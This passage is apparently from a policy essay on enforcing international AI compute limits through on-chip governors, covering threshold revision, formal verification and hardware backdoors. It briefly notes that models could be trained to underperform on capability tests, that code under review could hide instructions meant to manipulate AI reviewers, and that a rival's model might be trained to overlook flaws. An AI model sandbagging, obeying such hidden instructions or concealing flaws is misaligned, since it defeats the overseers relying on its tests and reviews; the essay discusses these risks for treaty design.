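The formula assumes that training efficiency grows smoothly. Developers have also found ways to add capability that total training compute reflects poorly or not at all.

Distillation is the clearest case. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger BERT model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ansari recounts a loophole that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified, in which a developer could train a "teacher" above the threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled "student" below the threshold.

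Petrie and Aarne's log would partly close this gap, because a student model would inherit its teacher's compute count and exceed the limit as a result. But if a developer collected answers from a foreign company's public model over the internet, those answers would arrive as unexplained outside data with no compute count. The rule would also burden lawful work. If a company trained a teacher with 8×10^25 FLOP under a limit of 10^26, each student could use no more than 2×10^25 FLOP of its own, including the computation used to generate its training examples.

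A governor applying the MIRI draft would count reinforcement learning toward the total, but reinforcement learning has recently yielded much more capability per FLOP than further pre-training. By one estimate in Epoch AI's overview, the step from ordinary to early reasoning models raised scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. If such a step came soon after a treaty set its limit at 10^26 FLOP, developers could use 10^25 FLOP to reach scores on those tests that had previously required 10^26.

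GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reportedly took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter article, attributes OpenAI's gains in this period to post-training and reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 capability scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 in its strongest setting scores 2.65. A threshold between the compute totals for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

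This case needs some caution because OpenAI does not publish its training totals, so outsiders have to estimate them. Comparisons between companies can be even more misleading. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with around a fifth of the compute. Projected over a year, that would be a more than 200-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency, which reflects a difference between two companies rather than the field's rate of progress.

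A training total does not include the computation used at inference. A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. Either method can make a finished model more capable without changing its weights. Scher thinks the cost of inference is mostly too small to matter for catastrophic risks, and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. If he is right, a treaty could not rely on the cost of inference to constrain the use of a capable model trained below the limit.

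### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, sees these problems as a reason not to base policy on compute thresholds. According to Ansari, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so a threshold written into law will probably fail to reduce risk. The policy analyst Dean Ball also considers compute a poor predictor of risk.

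Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defend compute thresholds for a narrower purpose, as a first filter to select the models that deserve a closer look. Regulators can know a planned training run's compute before it starts, but they can test a model's abilities only once it exists. An inaccurate filter can still be useful if it doesn't miss too many dangerous models and a better test follows.

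Whether a compute threshold misses too many models depends on where dangerous capabilities first appear. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that greater efficiency gives more people access to any given capability and also lets the leading developers go further with their larger budgets. If a leader's compute grows 4.1× a year and efficiency grows 3×, its effective compute grows about 12× a year, and new capabilities will probably still appear first in very large runs. A threshold set at the frontier would catch those runs, giving governments some time to prepare before the same capabilities became cheap.

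This answers part of Hooker's objection, since a threshold can identify the most advanced models without measuring how dangerous they are. But it doesn't help with capabilities that have already spread. Ansari also cites work by Puri showing that models well below existing thresholds can pose significant risks.

### Reporting duties and automatic prohibitions

Most of this dispute concerns domestic rules, such as the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A chip that stops at a compute limit uses the same kind of number, but mistakes have different consequences.

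| Objection | Domestic duty to report | Automatic prohibition on a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Some large models are harmless | The developer does unnecessary paperwork | The chip stops lawful work |
| Capabilities get cheaper | Regulators receive no report on some capable models | Developers can lawfully build models that the parties meant to prevent |
| Distilled models owe their ability to a larger model | Officials can ask how the developer made the model | The governor needs a complete log of the teacher's computation |
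| Inference adds capability after training | Officials can ask how the developer will run the model | A cap on training has no effect |
| The rules for counting are ambiguous | Officials can settle cases as they arise | Programmers have to settle them in advance |

Hooker's point that compute predicts risk poorly is therefore a stronger objection to the prohibition. Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds as a filter doesn't apply to it, because a filter needs a second stage and a chip that stops at 10^26 FLOP has none. Treaty drafters could add one by requiring a signed permit above the threshold, much like the MIRI draft's advance approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. A developer with a harmless model would face some delay but could still train it.

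Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument also weakens under a binding cap, because leaders could not exceed it. Suppose the leader is at a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a rival can use 10^24 FLOP. If the rival's compute grows 4.1× a year, it will reach the cap in about 3.3 years. From then on, both can do equally large training runs, and either may develop new capabilities first, or both may at the same time. With only a reporting requirement, the leader would keep its hundredfold advantage if its compute grew at the same rate.

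To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap as efficiency rose. If efficiency grew 16× a year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.9×10^23 after two years, about an eighth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. According to Ansari, Puri warns that limits low enough to block small but dangerous systems would significantly disrupt ordinary academic and business use. With on-chip enforcement, the disruption would be immediate because every governor with the new ruleset would block work above the limit.

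In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that some people would still get small amounts of computing power outside any chip-based system. They think the system could still govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of serious international risk. That is reasonable if efficiency grows slowly. At the catch-up rates Scher measured, however, a small unregistered cluster could within a few years reproduce a model that once required a training run at the limit.

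The parties would also have to agree on which growth rate to use. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a cap that tracked growth of 3× a year would be 400 times higher after two years than one that tracked 60×. If the parties used 60× and the true rate was 3×, their chips would block runs far smaller than the treaty needed to block. The opposite mistake would let developers train models with hundreds of times more effective compute than the parties intended.

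## How could the limits be revised fast enough?

If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed cap permits twice as much effective compute after log 2 / log *g* years. Parties that want a cap to stay within a factor of two of what they agreed have to revise it at least that often. They can wait longer if they set the cap well below the level that worries them. A cap that starts *m* times lower than that level keeps some margin for

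log *m* / log *g*

years. The table applies this to the four published growth rates.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Twofold margin lasts | Tenfold margin lasts | Thousandfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 16× | 3 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60× | 2 months | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Regular treaty meetings would be too infrequent to keep a cap within a twofold margin. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the global compute cap that Miotti and Wasil drafted would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Between yearly meetings, a cap would drift by a factor of 3 to 60. Under the MIRI draft, review conferences would be three years apart, long enough for a cap to drift 27-fold even at the lowest rate.

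Chips could accept changes much more often. Their firmware might need an update every three months anyway, and Aarne and Petrie suggest monthly updates while the firmware is new. A new limit every three months would keep pace with growth of 16× a year, provided that the parties could agree on it each time and base it on recent evidence. At that rate, a limit based on six-month-old measurements is already four times too high when the chips receive it.

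### Whether the number should rise or fall

Parties that agree to revise a threshold may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, and it must amend the threshold as technology develops, for example when algorithms improve.

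Better algorithms could justify a lower threshold, because small training runs now produce more capable models. But under the Act, the threshold is also meant to reflect the state of the art, and the leading runs keep growing, which could justify a higher one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies.

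Whether a compute limit should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A filter that picks out the most advanced models has to rise with their training compute. If that compute grows 4.1× a year, the filter has to double about every six months. A cap that holds capability constant has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grows 3× a year, the cap has to fall to a third of its level each year, so a filter and a cap that start at the same number would be about 12 times apart after one year.

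Aarne and Petrie favour limits that follow the frontier. They argue that developers who stay ahead can use their models to build countermeasures, so an international scheme need not defend a fixed limit on capability indefinitely. This approach would not satisfy the states behind a treaty like MIRI's, which is meant to keep everyone below a certain capability. A treaty clause that promised only "regular revision in line with technical progress" would leave this dispute to the first review.

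### How long past revisions took

The European threshold dates from 2023. The duties attached to it have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can change the number without a new law, although the Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. It planned to brief member states on a revision in September 2025. By April 2026 it still had not committed to one, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026. Because the legal procedure is quick, most of the delay probably comes from the difficulty of agreeing on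 a number.

California's law on frontier AI, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it will fall more than ninefold in the 15 months between the signing and the first advice.

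American export controls on chips show how quickly companies can adapt to a threshold. The rule of October 2022 covered chips that combined high computing speed with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. The US government closed the gap in October 2023, a year after the first rule, by removing the connection speed criterion and judging chips on total performance and performance relative to size. Aarne and Petrie think that the revised definition covered the relevant chips, since smuggling then replaced legal workarounds.

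The revision did not recover the chips that Nvidia had already sold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and the MIRI draft uses that run as an example of one above its limit. A compute treaty would have the same problem if a loose limit let a developer finish a model, because lowering the limit later would not remove the model.

### Five designs for a moving limit

The table compares five ways to revise a limit. "Offline" means without new information from outside, so a data centre with no network connection is not offline if an operator carries in a signed file by hand.

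| Design | Who could manipulate it | If the parties misjudge progress | Can a chip apply it offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number set by hand | A party that blocks or delays revisions | The wrong number stays until all agree on another | Yes, until the next revision |
| Schedule agreed in advance | An operator who can turn back the chip's clock | The error grows every year | Yes, with a reliable clock |
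| Number tied to an efficiency index | Developers who hide efficient methods or tune models for the tests | The next measurement can correct it | No, it needs each new index value |
| Compute trigger, then capability tests | Developers whose models underperform on purpose, or testers who delay | If too low, extra tests; if too high, untested models | Only up to the trigger |
| Ban above a low level, with exceptions | Whoever grants the exceptions | No effect until dangerous runs fit under the level | The ban yes, each exception no |

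A schedule needs only one formula in the ruleset, which divides the starting cap by *g*^*t* after *t* years. With *g* set to 6, the cap would fall by about 14% a month. If efficiency actually grew 3× a year, the cap would be four times too strict after two years, and if it grew 16× a year, about seven times too loose. A schedule based on past growth is more likely to become too strict, because the treaty would probably slow progress. Clocks would also matter much more than under a fixed cap, because an operator who set a governor's clock back by a year would get a cap six times higher.

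A schedule would also change the negotiations. When the limit is set by hand, a state that benefits from a loose one can keep it by refusing to sign a revision. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every approver must sign, the most risk-tolerant one effectively sets the level of risk for the whole system. If the limit fell on a schedule, it would keep tightening while the parties argued, so the states that wanted more compute would have to seek a deal.

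An efficiency index avoids the need for a forecast but depends on uncertain measurements. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency is currently growing by between 2× and 50× a year. A cap tied to an index could therefore fall by half in a year or by a factor of 50, and each state would have a reason to argue for the measurement method that suited it. The state with the most efficient training methods could also keep them secret, which would keep the index lower and the cap higher for every state, including itself.

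A compute trigger tolerates error better. In the European system, a developer over the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On a chip, the governor could pause the run at the trigger until it received a signed test result. If the trigger was too low, developers would only have to run more tests. The parties could therefore set it with a tenfold margin and, at 3× or 6× a year, revise it once a year or less often.

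The tests are the weak point, because a developer could train its model to do badly on them. According to Aarne and Petrie, a chip could run the tests privately only if they were fully automatic and robust against cheating. Otherwise, they suggest, human testers could question a model interactively without learning its technical details. Testers could also delay a rival's run by working slowly, unless the treaty set a deadline and specified what happens if they miss it.

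Aarne and Petrie suggest that a ban with exceptions might be acceptable if a serious incident convinced states that advanced AI is dangerous but left them unsure how dangerous. The first ruleset could ban all workloads above a moderate FLOP level, and later updates could permit particular kinds of work. The early disruption would be limited because almost all existing chips would have no governor, and the new chips could first be used in data centres that only ran approved models.

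Each update under this design gives owners more freedom, so they have a reason to install it without being forced. Aarne and Petrie use the term "ratchet" for a rule that can only become more permissive. A ratchet protects owners from abusive updates, but it also prevents the parties from lowering the limit when progress makes smaller runs dangerous. Starting the limit a thousand times below the level feared to be dangerous would postpone that problem by 1.7 to 6.3 years.

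For a treaty that holds capability constant, the most practical choice is probably a schedule of falling limits that the parties can correct by hand. The schedule keeps working if talks stall, and a correction needs only one new number. The parties could add a capability test for the largest permitted runs once reliable tests exist.

### Changing a number or changing the program

An update can change the ruleset's parameters, its logic, or both. In the example program for the MIRI clause, the parameters were the limits of 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP and the 5% error margin. The logic included the steps that classify a workload and compare its FLOP count with the limit.

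Parameter changes could need fewer signatures than changes to the logic, but only if the logic restricts them. Otherwise, changing a number can have the same effect as changing a rule. A limit of zero would stop all training, and an error margin of 100% would make the low estimate zero, so the program could never return "not compliant". The parties could write the governor's code to reject any limit outside the range from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, and any update that cuts the limit by more than half, even if the signatures are valid. Moving the limit outside that range would then require the same approvals as a change to the logic.

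The cap's range covers a factor of 1,000, so a cap that started at the top would reach the bottom in 1.7 to 6.3 years. The limit on each step would also slow the response to a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. If each quarterly update could at most halve the cap, the parties would need three updates to offset an advance of that size.

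When efficiency improves smoothly, the parties only have to update the numbers in the rules. New sources of capability, such as computation at inference, often require new logic and sometimes new firmware. The fast procedure therefore covers gradual changes that researchers can already measure, but the parties would still need a slower one for changes in how developers build AI.

### Emergency changes in the MIRI draft

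The MIRI draft has a routine procedure for revising limits and an emergency one. Normally the technical body proposes changes to thresholds, and any member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term and can recall them.

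On a chip, an emergency change could be an update that expires after 30 days and restores the previous limit. A programmer would have to settle two points that the draft leaves open. Each member can veto the technical body's decisions, but it is unclear whether a veto can end an emergency change early. It is also unclear whether the Director-General can reissue the change when it expires. If so, one official could keep a limit in force for months against a council member's wishes, unless the council recalled the official, which also requires consensus.

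The draft also gives the technical body good evidence for revisions. Developers must submit their code, their data and an estimate of total FLOP before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and the body can test the finished models. It could therefore measure how much capability a given amount of compute yields, while outside researchers have to guess the compute. Scher and colleagues also want it to watch for new prompting methods that make old models perform better.

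The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the limits to be revised but also bans research that would improve algorithms, partly so that the limits need revising less often. If efficiency grew 3× a year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink threefold each year to give the same assurance. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would fall to 0.6 of an H100 after three years, and ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

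### What operators need

Frequent changes to the limits are expensive for developers, who commit chips and money long before a run begins. According to the AI Act's recitals, training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that they would accept a governor that added 1–2% to costs in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if regulation required it. If a lower limit stopped a 29-day run halfway, the cluster would lose about two weeks of work, or 4% of its yearly output.

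Slower clusters make this worse. A run of 9×10^25 FLOP takes 260 days on 10,000 chips. In that time, a limit lowered to match growth of 6× a year falls by a factor of 3.6, so a run that was legal at the start could be well over the limit by the end.

Letting a run already under way finish under the old limit would weaken the treaty less than it seems to, because the finished model's capability depends largely on the methods the developer chose at the start. The MIRI draft would help because it has inspectors approve the code in advance and lets developers make only small, pre-approved changes during the run. Permits would still need an end date, so that developers could not start runs just before the limit is cut and continue them slowly for years.

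Advance notice would also help operators plan, but the limits would rest on older evidence. Suppose the parties choose a new number every three months and announce it three months before it takes effect. By the time the next number replaces it, the evidence behind it is at least six months old. The cap would then be too loose by a factor of 1.7 if efficiency grew 3× a year, or 2.4 if it grew 6×. A treaty could probably tolerate errors of that size or allow for them in advance. At 60× a year the factor would be nearly 8, and the parties would have to choose between giving notice and keeping the limit close to its intended meaning.

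## How could a rival state check the code before signing it?

If the parties changed a limit every three months, each approver would have to decide four times a year whether to sign a new ruleset. Its engineers would want to check that the code meets its specification (the precise statement of what it should do), that the specification matches what the negotiators agreed, and that the code they examined is the code that will run on the chips. The first check isn't enough because code can meet a specification that contains the wrong limit, and correct code gives no protection if the chips run a different program.

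### Proof and what it takes on trust

Testing covers only the inputs someone tries. In the earlier Rego example, a tester who tried only training sessions of different sizes would never notice the wrong brackets. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the code obeys its specification for all possible inputs. A specialist writes the specification in a logical language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof.

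For the example cap, part of the specification might be that a training run without a permit gets the verdict

COMPLIANT only if 1.05 × *N* ≤ *L*

where *N* is the counted FLOP and *L* is the limit. A proof would cover every value of *N*, but it would take the count itself as given. If the counter missed half of the operations, the theorem would still be true and the cap would be twice as loose. Engineers use the term trusted base for everything that has to be right before a proof means anything in practice.

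The best-documented example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of the machine. Aarne and Petrie mention it as a possible component of a governor. *seL4* describes a proof that about 7,500 lines of its C code behave only in ways that a high-level specification allows. The proof first shows this for a detailed model of the kernel, then shows that the C code behaves only in ways that the model allows. It is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects can reuse. A commonly quoted figure of 25 person-years, from the research group Trustworthy Systems, also includes designing and programming the kernel.

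In the step from the model to the C code, the team found 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and automated analysis had caught only 16. The seL4 project reports that since 2009 nobody has found a case in which the verified code departs from its specification. This is the project's own claim, but its developers also report finding small defects in every kind of code that the proof leaves out.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those exclusions. They include a few hundred lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware itself. The original proof also took the compiler on trust, meaning the program that translates source code into the machine code a processor runs. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output as well.

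Two of the remaining assumptions matter particularly for a governor. The proof assumes that no other device writes to the kernel's memory, but AI chips and network cards constantly move data in and out of memory by themselves. Engineers would have to verify the software that controls those devices or physically separate the governor's memory from them. The proof that secrets stay secret does not cover timing, so it would not rule out a governor whose response time revealed the size of a model.

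### A cheaper compromise

Amazon's engineers did less proof work for Cedar, the policy language discussed earlier. They wrote a model of it in 1,673 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proved, for example, that the order in which Cedar reads the rules never changes its decision. The program that customers use has 15,693 lines of Rust and no such proof. Instead, a test system generates millions of random rules and requests every day, feeds them to both the model and the program, and flags any difference in their results. According to *How We Built Cedar*, the proofs found 4 bugs and random testing 21.

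The engineers also list nine bugs that the testing missed. One caused mistakes about whether something belonged to a group, and the generator never produced an input that revealed it. Another could send Cedar's rule checker into an endless loop, and they found it only when they tried to prove that the checker always finishes.

A state reviewing a governor built this way would need to study a model about a tenth as long as the program. The random tests would protect the state well against accidental faults, but less well against a programmer who knew how the test generator worked and planted a fault that only a very unusual input would trigger.

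### Security chips that already exist

Petrie and colleagues suggest basing the governor's hardware on an extension of OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for the security component that checks a machine's firmware. OpenTitan already ships in Chromebooks, and Caliptra is designed for data-centre chips.

OpenTitan's processor core is Ibex (lowRISC, *Ibex Inside*). lowRISC, the British non-profit that maintains Ibex, has a proof that the core follows the official RISC-V instruction set, which specifies what each instruction should do. The proof shows that, for the same inputs, the design and a formal version of the standard always produce the same memory operations in the same order. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* (2026) announced that anyone can now repeat the proof with free tools. It consists of about 900 properties and takes less than 45 minutes on a good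 machine. This suits a treaty well, because a suspicious state could run the proof itself. However, the proof covers only one configuration of Ibex, and it has some caveats about how the processor fetches instructions and about behaviour that the standard leaves open.

A processor core is only part of a security chip. Oberg, Rizzo and Kastner (2023), in *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust*, used a commercial tool to track where secret information could flow in OpenTitan's hardware. They found weaknesses that led to fixes in the design.

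A component can also compute the right answers and still be insecure. Caliptra includes a circuit called Adams Bridge for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Its power consumption can reveal information about the secret key, so the designers split secret values into random parts, a technique called masking. According to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026), Karabulut and Azarderakhsh still measured leakage from the first release. Saarinen found a weakness just by reading the published design, which did not split the key itself when signing.

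The vendor regards some of the disputed spots as intentional trade-offs, according to *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026). That may well be true, since full masking slows the hardware and takes up more chip area. But a rival government would find it hard to tell such a trade-off from a deliberate weakness.

### What AI reviewers find

Searching for flaws has recently become much easier. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that searches the code of OpenTitan, Caliptra and a related project, OpenPRoT. One agent summarises the project's design and security assumptions, others propose flaws file by file, and another tries to refute each proposal. For each flaw that isn't refuted, the system writes a test that demonstrates it in the project's own simulator or test environment.

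The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as real and previously unknown, although 37 of these come from repeated scans of the same firmware and include duplicates. A scan cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the model and the code. Scanning all six targets (72,200 lines) once would cost less than $600 with the researchers' default model. The security company NCC Group (2023) had reviewed the public code of Caliptra, one of the targets, three years earlier, but the code has changed since then, so its reviewers did not necessarily miss these flaws.

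A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. MacDonald and colleagues also tried the system on a Caliptra release from March 2026 that contained 34 security flaws its developers later fixed. It found 10 of them with one Google model and 17 with another. Five scans of the same firmware produced 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. Repeating scans and using several models would help.

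The human experts were inconsistent too, even though they worked on the same project. When more than one Caliptra maintainer judged the same finding, they agreed about half the time, no better than chance. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own, while another also counted missing safeguards. Rival states would need to agree on what counts as a security flaw, much as they would on what counts as a training run.

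MacDonald and colleagues also assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the AI, such as instructions hidden in comments. A treaty reviewer can't assume this about a rival's code. Stripping out the comments would help. A state would probably also want to use a model it had trained itself, because a rival's model might have been trained to overlook certain flaws.

AI could also reduce the work of writing proofs. AutoVerus, a system that Microsoft researchers and university colleagues presented in 2024, wrote complete proofs for more than 90% of 150 small programming tasks in Rust. One state could use AI to write the proof, and the others would only have to run the proof checker. They wouldn't have to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any faulty proof.

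But proving a whole system correct is much harder than these tasks. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants, facts that every part of the kernel has to preserve. Newer models may be able to do this work, but high scores on short exercises don't show that they can.

### Whether the specification says what was agreed

A proof assistant can't compare a specification with a treaty, because the treaty isn't written in logic. Cedar skipped the cap because the FLOP figure was missing, as its specification required, so every theorem about it would still have held.

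Specifications also contain ordinary mistakes. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the high-level specification and 200 in the detailed model. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the design. The team found these bugs because it had to make two descriptions of the same kernel agree. Similarly, each bloc in a treaty could write its own specification from the annex. The parties could then search for inputs on which the two differ and run both against the agreed test cases.

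A state worried about cheating would want a proof that no run can exceed the cap without a permit, while a state worried about its own data centres would want a proof that the governor never stops a run below the limit and sends out nothing except the verdict. Neither proof would rule out other hidden functions, such as a secret command that erases the owner's data. To exclude those, the specification has to describe everything the program may do, as seL4's does, and the proof has to show that the code does nothing else. This takes much more work than proving a few selected properties.

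### Programs written to deceive a reviewer

The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write code that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. In 2015 its organisers designed the task with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. According to Åkesson's *Faking Fissile Material*, entrants had to write a program that one country could use to check another's disarmament by detecting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a warhead. The program had to pass a code review and give false results under certain conditions, and its author had to be able to explain the fault away as a bug.

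*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports that more than 40 people or teams entered and describes all the entries as high quality. Linus Åkesson, a Swedish programmer, won with a short, readable program that would accept a fake warhead as real under realistic conditions that an adversary could create. NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* lists brevity, readability and plausible deniability among the judging criteria.

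Short, readable code is therefore not enough to protect a reviewer. A complete proof would help more, because it covers the conditions an adversary might engineer as well as normal ones. The contest also shows how hard it would be to accuse anyone of planting a flaw. Caliptra's developers fixed 34 security flaws in about seven months. There is no reason to think any were deliberate, and a planted flaw would look like another accident. If the parties verified most of the code, fewer flaws would remain and each would deserve more suspicion.

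A backdoor can also sit in a published standard. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating the random numbers used to make secret keys. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in 2006 without adequately explaining where its two fixed constants came from. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict the generator's output. In 2013 press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the method the next year.

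Every line of such a program could be correct and match the standard, so reviewers would have to ask why the designers chose each number. Other people can also take over a backdoor. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper disclosed that somebody had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers then found that the intruder had replaced one of Dual_EC's constants, apparently to gain the same power to predict its output.

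Even if a state had read every line of a governor's firmware, the compiler that translated it into machine code could have added a backdoor. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He showed how to modify a compiler so that it would add a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. He then made the compiler add both modifications whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so he could delete them from its source code. The source code of both programs would look clean, but the machine code would still contain the backdoor.

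The XZ backdoor exploited the software release process. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked for more than two years on XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools in most Linux systems, and gained the trust of its maintainer. In early 2024 this contributor released versions with hidden code that could let the holder of a particular key run commands on some servers. The code was in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but not in the public repository that developers normally read.

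Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower. Anyone could have inspected the files for weeks beforehand. A treaty organisation would have to check the packaged release as well as the repository, and consider who the project's long-standing contributors work for.

### The H20 dispute

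Suspicion of backdoors already affects AI chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in advanced chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer argued publicly that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

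Nvidia could not use the same defence for a chip with a governor, because a governor that enforces rules is meant to be able to stop the chip. The dispute would then be about who can stop it and under what conditions. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include having no backdoors for surveillance or control, having no intentional security flaws, and letting third parties verify the system's integrity. They expect firmware to be harder for auditors to verify on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated governor.

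OpenTitan's founders wanted an open design so that buyers wouldn't have to trust the manufacturer, as they must with a closed one. But attackers can also study an open design, as *SYNFI* (2022) points out. Open source also doesn't make a project neutral. CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification* names Google, AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft, all American companies, as the driving forces behind Caliptra. Chinese engineers can read all of its code, but they would probably want a say in its design before relying on it.

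### Matching the reviewed code to the chip

Britain faced this problem with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. From 2010 Huawei funded a centre near Oxford where British staff with security clearances examined the source code of its network equipment. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because Huawei's process for building its software made it hard to show that the code the staff had read was the code in the equipment.

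Reproducible builds would solve much of this problem. Compiling the same source code twice can give slightly different files because the tools insert details such as the date or a folder name. Developers can remove these differences so that anyone who compiles the source with the same tools gets an identical file. Each approver could then build the governor's firmware on its own computers and sign only if the result matched the proposed update bit for bit. Remote attestation would later show whether a chip was running that file.

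However, a reproducible build of a malicious program is still malicious. States that rebuilt the XZ release from its published package would all have got the same backdoored file. Their builds would also all contain the same backdoor if they used the compiler Thompson described.

David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, worked out a defence against Thompson's attack, which he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the parties want to check compiler A, and China has a compiler of its own. Chinese engineers use their compiler to compile A's source code. The resulting compiler should behave like A, although its machine code will differ because another compiler produced it. They then use it to compile A's source code again. If A has not been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the output will be identical to the file that A produces when it compiles its own source code. If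 A secretly modifies new versions of itself, the files will differ.

The test fails if both compilers contain the same backdoor, which is unlikely when rival states supply them. It also assumes that A's source code is clean. The parties could avoid depending on the compiler by using a tool like the one used for seL4 to check the machine code against the source.

lowRISC's proof covers only the design, so a rival state would also need to check that the manufactured chips match it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors from several blocs watch production and that laboratories thoroughly test a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices, with detailed imaging of at least some of the chips. If a manufacturer had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Secret training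 would require many altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie think an attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model, and sampling would almost never catch a single altered device.

### Joint design and rival governors

Dual_EC_DRBG shows why rivals might want to design the governor together and justify each choice. They could take any constants from a source nobody could manipulate, such as the digits of pi. Aarne and Petrie think detailed justification would make hidden weaknesses much harder to introduce, because a choice without a good reason would stand out. They think a new joint design would be especially valuable for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because physical defences are less suited to formal proof than software and the science behind them is less established.

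Joint design works less well if one side knows more than the other. In the 1970s, the NSA helped change some tables in DES, an American encryption standard, without explaining why. Critics suspected a backdoor. Around 1990, academic researchers discovered a new kind of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. One of the standard's designers later confirmed that his team had known of the attack. In that case, the designers used their secret knowledge to strengthen the tables, but a state with similar knowledge could argue persuasively for a design it knew how to break.

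If the blocs can't work together, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could build its own governor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one governor would be useless unless the other contained the same one. Countries outside both blocs could trust the system as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Using two governors might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

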